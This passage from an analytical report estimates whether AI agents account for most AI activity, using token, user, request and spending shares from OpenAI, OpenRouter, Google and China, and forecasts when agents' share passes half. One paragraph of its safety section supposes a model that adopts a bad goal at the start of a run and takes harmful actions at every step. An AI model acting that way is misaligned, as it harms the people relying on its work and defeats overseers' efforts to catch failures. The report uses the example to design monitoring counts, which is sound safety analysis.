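Those obstacles can last a long time. Johnston and colleagues draw on the economic historian Paul David's 1990 account of how factories moved from steam to electric power. At first, many factories replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the same layout and working habits. The larger gains came when they redesigned production around smaller motors, which let them rearrange the factory floor and change the order of tasks. These redesigns took decades to spread, partly because they were expensive.

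People can also start using agents without reorganizing their work. Someone who gives an agent a small job, waits for the result and reads it is working much as before, like the factory with a new central motor. The job itself changes when someone sets five agents to work and reviews the results later. By June 2026, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had started using agents, and more than a quarter had tried directing five or more. Elsewhere, most people who used agents still ran one at a time.

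Use of saved skills shows a similar gap. In one week of June, 96.2% of Codex users at OpenAI used at least one skill, about three times the share at other organizations. Johnston and colleagues found that user-written skills were also most common at OpenAI.

If agents follow the pattern of electric motors, the number of people who use them could rise quickly while parallel, unattended work spreads much more slowly. Johnston and colleagues suggest the change may be faster this time because a team can try a new way of working with agents for a week and go back if it fails, whereas a factory had to replace buildings and machinery.

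That is true of experiments by a single team. An organization that wants agents to work unattended also has to give them access to its files, decide who answers for their mistakes and find time to review their work. This is more like redesigning the plant than buying the motor. The change need not take decades, since OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments went from almost no use of Codex to relying on it in about four months, but OpenAI already had the access, expertise and will to do it.

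## Are agents already most of AI activity?

By June 2026, agents accounted for most AI activity among OpenAI staff, whether one counts people or output tokens. For everyone else, the answer depends on the measure and the group of users.

| Measure | Are agents the majority? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | No | About 3% of OpenAI's weekly audience in September 2026, and 17.3% of its organizational users in June |
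| Sessions | Probably not | About 2% of conversations on OpenRouter in autumn 2026, by a rough estimate |
| Requests | No on OpenRouter, unknown elsewhere | 21% in November 2026 |
| Output tokens | Yes for OpenAI's organizational users, no for its individual users, unknown for the industry | 63.3% and 16.5% in June 2026 |
| All tokens | Yes on OpenRouter, unknown for the industry | 79% in November 2026 |
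| Computing power | Probably a narrow yes on OpenRouter, unknown elsewhere | 54% of spending in November 2026 |

### How a minority of users can account for most tokens

Suppose a company has N users, who receive T output tokens in all. A fraction p of the users have an agent, and agents write a fraction s of the tokens. The average agent user then gets sT/(pN) tokens from agents, while the average user gets (1 − s)T/N tokens from chat. The ratio between these two amounts is

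r = (s / (1 − s)) / p.

For organizational users in OpenAI's June study, s is 0.633 and p is 0.173, so r is about 10. For individual users, s is 0.165 and p is below 0.01, so r is at least about 20.

This compares agent users with the average user's chats, not with their own chats. If organizational Codex users chat twice as much as the average user, they get only five times as many tokens from Codex as from ChatGPT.

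Token counts from OpenAI's legal staff offer a partial check on the ratio of agent to chat output. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Legal staff hardly used Codex before 2026, so nearly all of their November tokens came from chat. Someone who kept chatting as before and added ten times as much output from an agent would see an 11-fold rise, close to the 13-fold rise observed. But the ratio probably varies a lot between jobs, since the median researcher's output rose more than 50-fold over the same period.

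Rearranging the formula gives agents' share of output tokens as pr/(1 + pr), which is more than half when p is greater than 1/r. If r is 10, agents write most of the tokens once more than 10% of users have one. If r is 20, the threshold is 5%.

### People, turns and requests

Google's figures also suggest that agent users are a small minority. In July's *Q2 2026 earnings call*, chief executive Pichai (2026) reported 2.4 million weekly users for Antigravity, Google's platform for building software with agents, and 950 million monthly users for its chatbot app, Gemini. That is about one Antigravity user for every 400 Gemini users. The comparison mixes weekly and monthly counts, and it leaves out agents inside the Gemini app, such as the personal agent Gemini Spark. Those agents would need hundreds of millions of users for agent users to be a majority.

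The tool-use rates that Johnston and colleagues reported, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns, make an agentic majority of turns at OpenAI very unlikely. If Codex handled a fraction x of all turns, the share of turns with a tool call was

0.603x + 0.219(1 − x),

which passes one half only if x is above 73%. Codex would have needed about 2.7 times as many turns as ChatGPT.

Most turns on OpenAI's products in June were not agentic, even if a single web search counts as agent activity. Fewer than 1% of individual users used Codex. For most turns in this group to be agentic, the average Codex user would have needed at least 270 Codex turns for every ChatGPT turn by the average user. Among organizational users, the figure is about 16. But organizational Codex users got only about 10 times as many output tokens from Codex as the average user got from chat. If they took 16 times as many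 turns, each Codex turn would have produced less text than a ChatGPT turn, which is implausible because Codex turns often contain many steps.

On OpenRouter, the published averages imply about 55 human conversations for every agentic one. At 6 requests per human conversation and 112 per agentic one, agents would make about 25% of the two groups' requests (112 of every 442). This is reasonably consistent with the 21% that OpenRouter reports, since its total also includes requests from keys it labels mixed.

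### Who writes most of the output at OpenAI?

Whether agents wrote most of the output for all of OpenAI's customers together in June depends on how much output organizational and individual users each received. Let w be organizations' share of the output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT, leaving out OpenAI's own staff. Agents' combined share is

0.633w + 0.165(1 − w),

which exceeds one half only if w is at least 72%. Neither the June study nor OpenAI's August enterprise report gives this split.

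Suppose, for illustration, that individual users outnumber organizational users by 20 to 1. For organizations to receive the required 72% of the output, the average organizational user would need about 50 times as many tokens as the average individual. Heavier use of Codex explains only a small part of that gap, so the average organizational user would also need about 22 times as much output from ordinary chat. That seems too high, so agents probably did not write most of the combined output in June. Organizations could reach 72% more easily if there were fewer individuals per organizational user.

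That may have changed by September, when about 3% of OpenAI's weekly audience used an agent. At that share, the formula implies that agents write most of the output if r is at least 34 across all users. That threshold is higher than the June ratio for organizations and the minimum for individuals. But r can be higher for all users combined than for either group, because agent users come disproportionately from organizations, where people probably use AI more heavily, while most chat users are individuals. Light use of ChatGPT Work by newcomers would lower r, however.

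These calculations also leave out OpenAI's API, through which other companies run agents, chatbots and bulk jobs such as sorting a million customer reviews. Including it could push agents' share of the total above or below half. On OpenRouter, which also serves developers through an API, agents used most of the tokens but wrote less than half of the output.

### What the industry's totals include

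Google reports one of the largest token totals. In May 2026, its products and services were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or a little over 100 trillion a day, up from about 480 trillion a month a year earlier (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). The total does not separate agents from chat, search summaries and bulk jobs.

Search summaries alone could account for a substantial share of all tokens. More than 2.5 billion people a month see AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above search results. If, for illustration, Google writes a billion summaries a day and a model reads 10,000 tokens of web pages for each, that would come to 10 trillion tokens a day, about a tenth of the total. Those tokens would come from neither chat nor agents. Because of uses like this, agents could use more tokens than chat without accounting for most of the total.

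Google's API handled about 19 billion tokens a minute in May, or 27 trillion a day. If Google's total token count includes this traffic, the API accounted for about a quarter of it. Even if agents had used every API token, they would also have needed to use nearly as many tokens in Google's own products to make up half of the total.

Some of those tokens came from agents. Google's staff were using more than 3 trillion tokens a day through AI developer tools, including Antigravity, up from half a trillion in March, but this was only about 3% of the company's total. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that API traffic had grown to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October, more than four times its level a year earlier. A rapid spread of agents could explain this growth, but customers also use the API for chatbots and bulk jobs.

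China's National Data Administration counted 21.1 quadrillion tokens used nationwide in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). Daily use rose from over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end, and passed 140 trillion in March 2026.

TechNode reports that the daily figure exceeded 500 trillion in June, and 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* also puts it above 500 trillion. That would be about a 3.6-fold rise in three months, after a rise of about 40% in the previous three. The figure may be right, but a change in what is counted could explain part of such a jump. Presenters at a conference in November still used the March number, according to 央广网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026).

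A July report by TechNode (2026) links China's growth to wider use of agents. That link is plausible, but the report doesn't give agents' share of the total. Neither did the head of the data administration in a November speech, as summarized in 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026). He promised standards for metering and billing tokens, and for evaluating quality. Billing requires an accurate count of tokens, but not a record of whether a person was supervising the work.

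The investor Tunguz cites a count of more than 250 Microsoft customers on course to process over a trillion tokens each in a year. The count doesn't show how much of this usage came from agents, because a customer could also reach a trillion tokens with a popular chatbot or by classifying a large archive of documents.

Adding these totals together would not give a reliable worldwide figure, because they cover different months and a request that goes through OpenRouter to a Google model can appear in both companies' counts. Of these sources, only OpenRouter counts agents separately, and it handles too little of the world's language-model use to show whether agents account for most AI activity worldwide.

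### Do agents use most of the computing power?

Token counts are a poor measure of computing power because a large model does more calculation per token than a small one, and cached tokens need far less calculation than new ones. The cost of the same service also changes over time. In July, Pichai reported that engineering and hardware improvements had cut the cost of a response in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, to its lowest level since launch.

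Prices give a rough way to adjust for these differences. OpenRouter's average prices suggest weights of 1 for a cached token, 8 for new input and 28 for output. In September, agentic keys used 700 tokens for every 100 used by human keys. With those weights, the 700 agentic tokens come to about 1,330 units, and the 100 human tokens come to between about 770 and 1,040, depending on how many were cached. Agents would then account for 56% to 63% of the two groups' computing work, despite using seven times as many tokens.

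This is close to agents' 54% share of OpenRouter spending in November, which suggests a narrow majority there. But prices reflect profits and discounts as well as computing costs, and the weights average over models with very different prices. The weights may also understate how much computation agents use. A model draws on its whole context for each token it writes, so an output token takes more computation after 100,000 tokens of context than after 1,000, though customers often pay the same price for both.

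Neither estimate covers the whole industry. AI companies also use computing power to train and test models, and an industry-wide estimate would depend partly on whether agents that practice tasks during training count as agent activity.

### A majority of agent tokens is not a majority of long runs

Agents can account for a large share of tokens by doing many short tasks or a few long ones. With the starting context and growth per step from the earlier coding example, a run of 10 tool calls uses about 145,000 input tokens, and a run of 300 calls uses about 48 million, or about as many as 330 of the shorter runs.

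Long runs are a tiny minority of turns in interactive use of coding agents, but they may account for most of the agents' working hours.

It is unknown whether runs that start on a timer or from a script make up most AI activity, and many of these runs may be short. No public data series appears to count long unattended runs across AI use. Counting them would require recording how each run began, how long the agent worked, how many actions it took and when a person next looked at the result. AI companies can record most of this for their own apps, but not for agents that other companies build through their APIs.

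### Which measure fits the safety question?

For safety, the number of risky runs matters more than their share of AI activity. If chat use doubles while the number of overnight agent runs stays the same, agents' share falls, but the expected number of failures in those runs does not fall.

Short chats and long runs also expose a model to different kinds of context. A thousand short chats may come from a thousand people with unrelated questions, so a failure that depends on an unusual request has a thousand chances to occur, compared with one in a long run. A long run begins with a single request, but the agent then meets obstacles, reads files nobody mentioned and builds on its own earlier decisions. A failure that depends on an agent struggling for hours toward a difficult goal can occur only in a long run.

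The simple product of occasions and failure rate from the start of the discussion therefore becomes a sum,

N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + N₃p₃ + …,

with one term for each kind of context. User counts and token counts both hide these terms. A token count does give long runs extra weight, but mostly for rereading, which is not a measure of danger.

Counting actions has a different problem, because the steps in a run are not independent. Suppose a model takes a harmful action on one step in 10,000. If the risk at each step were independent, about 3% of 300-step runs would contain a harmful action. If the model instead adopts a bad goal at the start of one run in 10,000 and acts on it at every step, only 0.01% of runs contain harmful actions, but each of those contains 300. The average is 0.03 harmful actions per run in both cases. A developer needs to count both the harmful actions and the runs that contain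 them to tell isolated mistakes from sustained misbehavior.

The number of runs can also overstate how varied agents' work is. An agent that checks for bugs every hour completes 168 runs in a week, all from the same instructions and mostly on the same files. It has many opportunities to repeat a known mistake but will rarely encounter a new kind of situation.

Johnston and colleagues suggest that user counts and message volumes will become less informative as agents spread, and that researchers may need to track task complexity, running time, parallel work and the reuse of saved procedures. Those measures suit their interest in how work is changing, but for safety the most useful count would be the number of runs, grouped by the size of the goal, how long the agent runs unsupervised and what it has permission to change. Permissions matter because agents do different work from chatbots. In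 OpenAI's enterprise data, writing was the most common use of ChatGPT, while nearly 75% of messages to agents were for coding or for running systems or other agents.

The choice of measure also affects which cases a company tests. If it drew 100,000 conversations at random from traffic with OpenRouter's estimated mix, about 1,800 would be agentic. If the upper estimate for Claude Code applied, one in 250 of those, or about seven, would contain a turn longer than 45 minutes. Sampling in proportion to tokens would make nearly 90% of the draws agentic, but it would favor agents that read a lot over those that can do a lot of harm. A company that wants to study long unattended runs has to select them deliberately.

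## When might autonomous runs become the majority?

There is no public count of long unattended runs, so forecasters can only project the shares that companies publish, such as agents' share of tokens, spending, requests or users. These shares reach 50% on very different dates.

### The S-shaped adoption curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people remain who haven't switched. The simplest model of this is the logistic curve. It assumes that the share s grows in proportion to the people who have switched, because others learn from them, and also to the people who have not:

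ds/dt = ks(1 − s).

The curve is easiest to use through the odds, s/(1 − s), which compare those who have switched with those who haven't. In this model the odds grow by a constant percentage each day, so their logarithm rises in a straight line:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = a + kt.

Here a is the starting value and k is the pace. The logarithm is zero when the share is one half, so a forecaster can draw a line through past values and see where it crosses zero.

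In Johnston and colleagues' data, the average engineer at OpenAI's business customers got about 5.4% of output tokens from Codex at the start of 2026 and 26.8% on June 11. The odds (the Codex share divided by the remaining share) rose from 0.057 to 0.366 in those 161 days, doubling about every 60 days. At the same pace, they would have reached 1, a Codex share of 50%, after another 87 days, around September 6, 2026.

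That date has passed, but the forecast is still untested because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer figure for the average engineer. Its August report gave only the total for enterprise customers, and that figure was also for June.

The projected date depends much more on the choice of curve than on rounding, because many curves pass through the same two points. "Quintupled" could mean anything from 4.5-fold to 5.5-fold, but that range moves the date by only about five days either way.

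| Curve through the same two points | Average engineer reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth | Mid-August 2026 |
| S-curve that levels off at 100% | Early September 2026 |
| S-curve that levels off at 60% | Late October 2026 |
| Straight line | Early December 2026 |
| S-curve that levels off at 40% | Never |

The curve could plausibly level off below 100%, because OpenAI's data miss any work that engineers give to other companies' agents. If enough engineers coded with Claude Code, the curve would flatten early, no matter how much those engineers relied on agents.

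Changes in the user base can also shift the average. Suppose 100 engineers have an average Codex share of 26.8%, and 50 more join with a 90% share because their employer bought OpenAI accounts mainly for Codex. The average rises to 48%, even though none of the first 100 has changed how they work. New customers who only chat would lower it.

### How well would the method have worked?

OpenRouter's figures cover a longer period, so they can be used to test a projection. Agentic keys used 8% of its tokens in October 2025, according to EconoTimes, and 19% in December. A forecaster extrapolating from those two points would have predicted a majority by mid-March 2026 and a 98% share by November.

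The first prediction was reasonable. Agentic keys passed human keys in early February and had a clear majority of all tokens by October at the latest. But their share in November was 79%, and the remaining 21% was about ten times what the line implied.

Growth in the ratio of agentic to human tokens, which excludes the mixed keys, also slowed. The ratio doubled about every 78 days between February 6 and August 10. It was then doubling about every 160 days until late November, when it was 8.3 to 1 by OpenRouter's figure.

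Use inside OpenAI, by contrast, accelerated. In its legal and recruiting departments, Codex's share took about three months to climb from near zero to 20%, then reached 75% within another month, a twelvefold rise in the odds. A straight line through the first three months would have predicted a Codex majority much later than it happened.

Assuming a constant pace is therefore reasonable for a few months but not for a year. The projected date could easily be off by several months in either direction, even with better data than two points.

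### The date depends on the measure

The table applies the same method to other measures. Each row uses only two points, so the dates are rough.

| Agents' share of | Earlier figure | Later figure | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 19%, December 2025 | 79%, November 2026 | Between February and October 2026 |
| Spending on OpenRouter | About 20%, December 2025 | 54%, November 2026 | About October 2026 |
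| The average organizational engineer's output tokens | About 5.4%, January 2026 | 26.8%, June 2026 | September 2026, untested |
| Requests on OpenRouter | About 2%, December 2025 | 21%, November 2026 | Mid-2027 |
| OpenAI's weekly users | About 0.4%, June 2026 | About 3%, September 2026 | Spring 2027 |

The 2% share of requests is an estimate. In December 2025, agents accounted for 19% of tokens, and OpenRouter reports that the average agentic request had 11 times as many tokens as the average human one. Agents therefore made roughly 2% of requests, or somewhat more if keys labeled "mixed" also sent long requests.

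The date for OpenAI's users is the least reliable in the table because the June count covered only Codex, while the September count also included ChatGPT Work. A projection based only on growth from late September to mid-October, when the count passed 40 million, reaches half of 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2027 instead of April.

The median Claude Code turn stayed under a minute while the length of task that models could complete doubled every few months, so extending its trend gives no date for when the typical use of AI will become a long autonomous run. The data do support a date for when agents will account for most tokens or spending.

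### What analysts and sellers expect

Goldman Sachs expects agents to account for only a minority of AI queries by 2030, about 30%, according to Digital Citizen's *Goldman Sachs expects agentic AI to drive a huge jump*. The bank's own *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (May 2026) forecasts that 12% of knowledge workers will use agents in 2030 and 37% in 2040. The bank simulated uses such as booking travel and answering customer calls, and counted the tokens they needed. It expects token consumption to rise 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion a month.

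The bank's token forecast already looks low. A 24-fold rise to 120 quadrillion tokens a month implies a 2026 starting point of 5 quadrillion. Google processed 3.2 quadrillion in May, and China's official count for March was about 4 quadrillion. Together these exceed the bank's figure for the whole world, unless the bank was counting something narrower. The forecast also implies growth of about 2.2-fold a year, whereas Google's total grew nearly sevenfold in the year to May.

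The forecast for workers could also be too low. If the world has about a billion knowledge workers, 12% of them is 120 million people. OpenAI's agents had 40 million weekly users in October, four times as many as in July, though some people use them only for personal tasks.

Two other forecasts use different measures. 中财网's *AI Token爆发式增长 云巨头迎万亿风口* (2026), a Chinese news brief from July, cites an unnamed research report's forecast that agents will use about 84% of the more than 260 quadrillion tokens used worldwide each month in 2030. Readers can't check the report's method, but 84% is only slightly above the share OpenRouter already records. The research firm Gartner expects the cost of running agents to rise more than fivefold by 2028 even as the price per token falls, according to Chen (2026) in *Gartner*.

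Companies that sell AI make bolder forecasts. Huawei, which sells AI chips and cloud services, expects the world's yearly token consumption to rise 100,000-fold by 2035 (TechNode, 2026, *Huawei predicts global annual token consumption will rise 100,000-fold by 2035*). Starting from 2025, consumption would have to more than triple every year. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in August to expect "agents running all the time, working with other agents running all the time", but he didn't say when, so the forecast can't be proved wrong (Duprey, 2026, *Rise of the Machines*).

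None of these forecasts counts runs by how long an agent works unsupervised.

### Who has been wrong, and in which direction?

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

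Some forecasts were far too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July.

Todd's rule for company leaders fits a forecast by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which sells agents. He predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that prediction as missed. Most departments at OpenAI switched to agents in the first months of 2026, so the prediction was only months early. The site had settled only five forecasts by August, chosen from the "loudest", so its overall score is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

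*AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive scenarios, was only moderately too fast. Published in 2025, it described a rapid path to AI that outperforms people at everything. Two of its writers concluded in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75% (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

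Most of these forecasts concern what models can do or what companies earn, so they are indirect evidence about forecasts of agent use. Forecasters who underestimate models don't necessarily underestimate how fast people change their habits. The error was smaller for the one measure of adoption Todd includes. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most also expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd judges that they were right.

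The misses also share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would continue, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the fast and slow trends. Progress followed the fast trend. Todd had corrected for this by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. A forecast that starts from the fast trend today already includes that correction, so raising it because earlier forecasts were too low would correct for the same error twice. Cotra may have overcorrected in March 2026, when Cotra responded to a single new model by forecasting 100-hour time horizons for the end of the year.

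Goldman Sachs' forecasts for 2030 are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, especially its forecasts for tokens. The dates in sellers' forecasts should be some months later.

### What could slow the shift

Chips are scarce, and agents are a large part of the reason. Goldman Sachs analyst Jim Schneider said in May that the industry could easily have met demand from chatbots alone. He expected a shortage for the next 12 to 18 months, because a new chip factory can take three years to build. In August Nvidia said it had supply for about 70% of expected demand and warned of shortages in memory and power, according to Duprey.

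Scarcity limits how much AI people can use, but it may not reduce agents' share. Providers that have to ration computing power could favor companies that pay for agents over people who chat for free. But agents also use much more energy per query. Chen cites a 2026 paper from the South Korean university KAIST, which found that they used up to 136.5 times as much as ordinary chatbots, while the chips sat idle more than half the time between steps. Using that idle time would ease the shortage without new factories.

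Price is already holding some customers back. In early 2026, Uber's technology chief said its engineers had used up a year's budget for Claude Code in four months, 凤凰网 reported. Weekly spending on OpenRouter has grown more slowly than token use since early October, and the company suggests that customers may have started managing their costs more urgently.

Caching has cut the cost of agentic tokens, but most of the possible saving has already been made. At Claude Sonnet 5's list prices, OpenRouter calculates that a million typical agentic tokens cost about $0.51, with 87% of them cached. At January's cached share of about 60%, the same million would cost about $1.00. If 99% were cached and the rest were output, they would still cost about $0.30. Further large savings have to come from cheaper models or chips. Goldman Sachs estimates that chipmakers' cost per token is falling 60% to 70% a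 year, so such savings are possible.

The time people need to check work is harder to reduce. Someone who checks results for two hours a day, at ten minutes each, can review 12 runs a day however fast the agents become. Johnston and colleagues cite research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on the same problem in software, where large gains on individual tasks lead to much smaller gains in finished products because the later human steps remain a bottleneck. Checking time limits the number of runs people review more than the number of tokens, since each run can use more tokens.

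There is less evidence about security incidents, and none of the usage series shows a fall that an incident clearly caused. Johnston and colleagues say adoption in organizations may depend partly on security requirements and permissions, and Goldman Sachs names compliance and repeated testing as reasons businesses are slow to adopt agents. A serious incident could lead companies to withdraw permissions they have already granted. The security weaknesses in agent-written code in the Stanford logs suggest one way such an incident could start.

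Governments can delay new models. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to restrict early access to GPT-5.6 to a few approved business customers while it assessed the model's safety, according to media reports summarized in 凤凰网's *你的Codex 可能只解锁了1%，大神让它一天肝71小时* (2026). This probably had little effect on adoption, because older models can easily do most of what people delegate to agents, and by October OpenRouter was listing prices for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

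### What could speed it up

The fastest route is for companies to make an agent the default, as OpenAI and Anthropic began to do when they merged their agents into their chat apps. If OpenAI's software handed a task to an agent for one in ten of its weekly users, that would be 120 million people, three times the October count. These people wouldn't have to choose to adopt agents, so an adoption curve fitted to earlier data would miss the jump. Goldman Sachs points to agents in China that already take over a person's smartphone to book flights or sort email in the background. Such tasks are often short, so this route would raise the number of agent users much faster than the number of long runs.

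Scheduled runs could outnumber chats even if few people set them up. A job that runs every hour produces 168 runs a week. If the average person has ten chat conversations a week, scheduled runs would outnumber chats if 6% of people set up one such job. Hermes Agent, which can start jobs on a timer, led OpenRouter's application rankings in the autumn, though the rankings don't show how many of its runs begin that way.

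Agents can also start other agents, and then the number of runs no longer depends on how many messages people send. Cotra argues that large projects suit this better than small ones, because a month-long software project breaks into pieces that workers can do in parallel, while a one-hour debugging job can't usefully be shared. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, manager agents might divide projects of any size among other agents. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

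Claude Code handed work to a subagent in nearly half of the sessions in the Stanford logs, so the simplest form of delegation between agents is already routine. A manager agent that keeps other agents working for days would be a much larger change, and the published usage data contain few signs of it outside AI companies.

### Observations that would settle it

Several of these projections will be testable during 2027, if the companies keep publishing the same measures.

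| Date of the data | Measure | Fast transition | Slow transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Average organizational engineer's Codex share | About 80% | Under 50% |
| End of March 2027 | OpenAI's weekly agent users | Over 400 million | Under 150 million |
| June 2027 | Agents' share of OpenRouter requests | About half | Under 30% |
| June 2027 | Median Claude Code turn | Several minutes | Still under a minute |

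The 80% for engineers comes from extending the S-curve to the end of the year. A figure near 55% would fit either a straight line or an S-curve with a ceiling of 60%, and only another reading some months later could distinguish them. The thresholds for OpenAI's users come from the faster and slower lines through its 2026 counts. If OpenAI makes an agent the default for everyone, the count could pass 400 million without people delegating any more work, so measuring the shift would also require data on how long the agents run.

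Median turn length is the test least likely to give a false positive, because neither a few heavy users nor relabeling an old product can change it much. It can still miss a transition that happens in scheduled runs, which Anthropic's interactive data exclude.

Goldman Sachs estimates that the chip shortage will end between May and November 2027. If agents' token use then grows faster, the shortage was an important limit on their use. If it doesn't, the limit is more likely to be the time people need to check agents' work, or a lack of long tasks they want to hand over.
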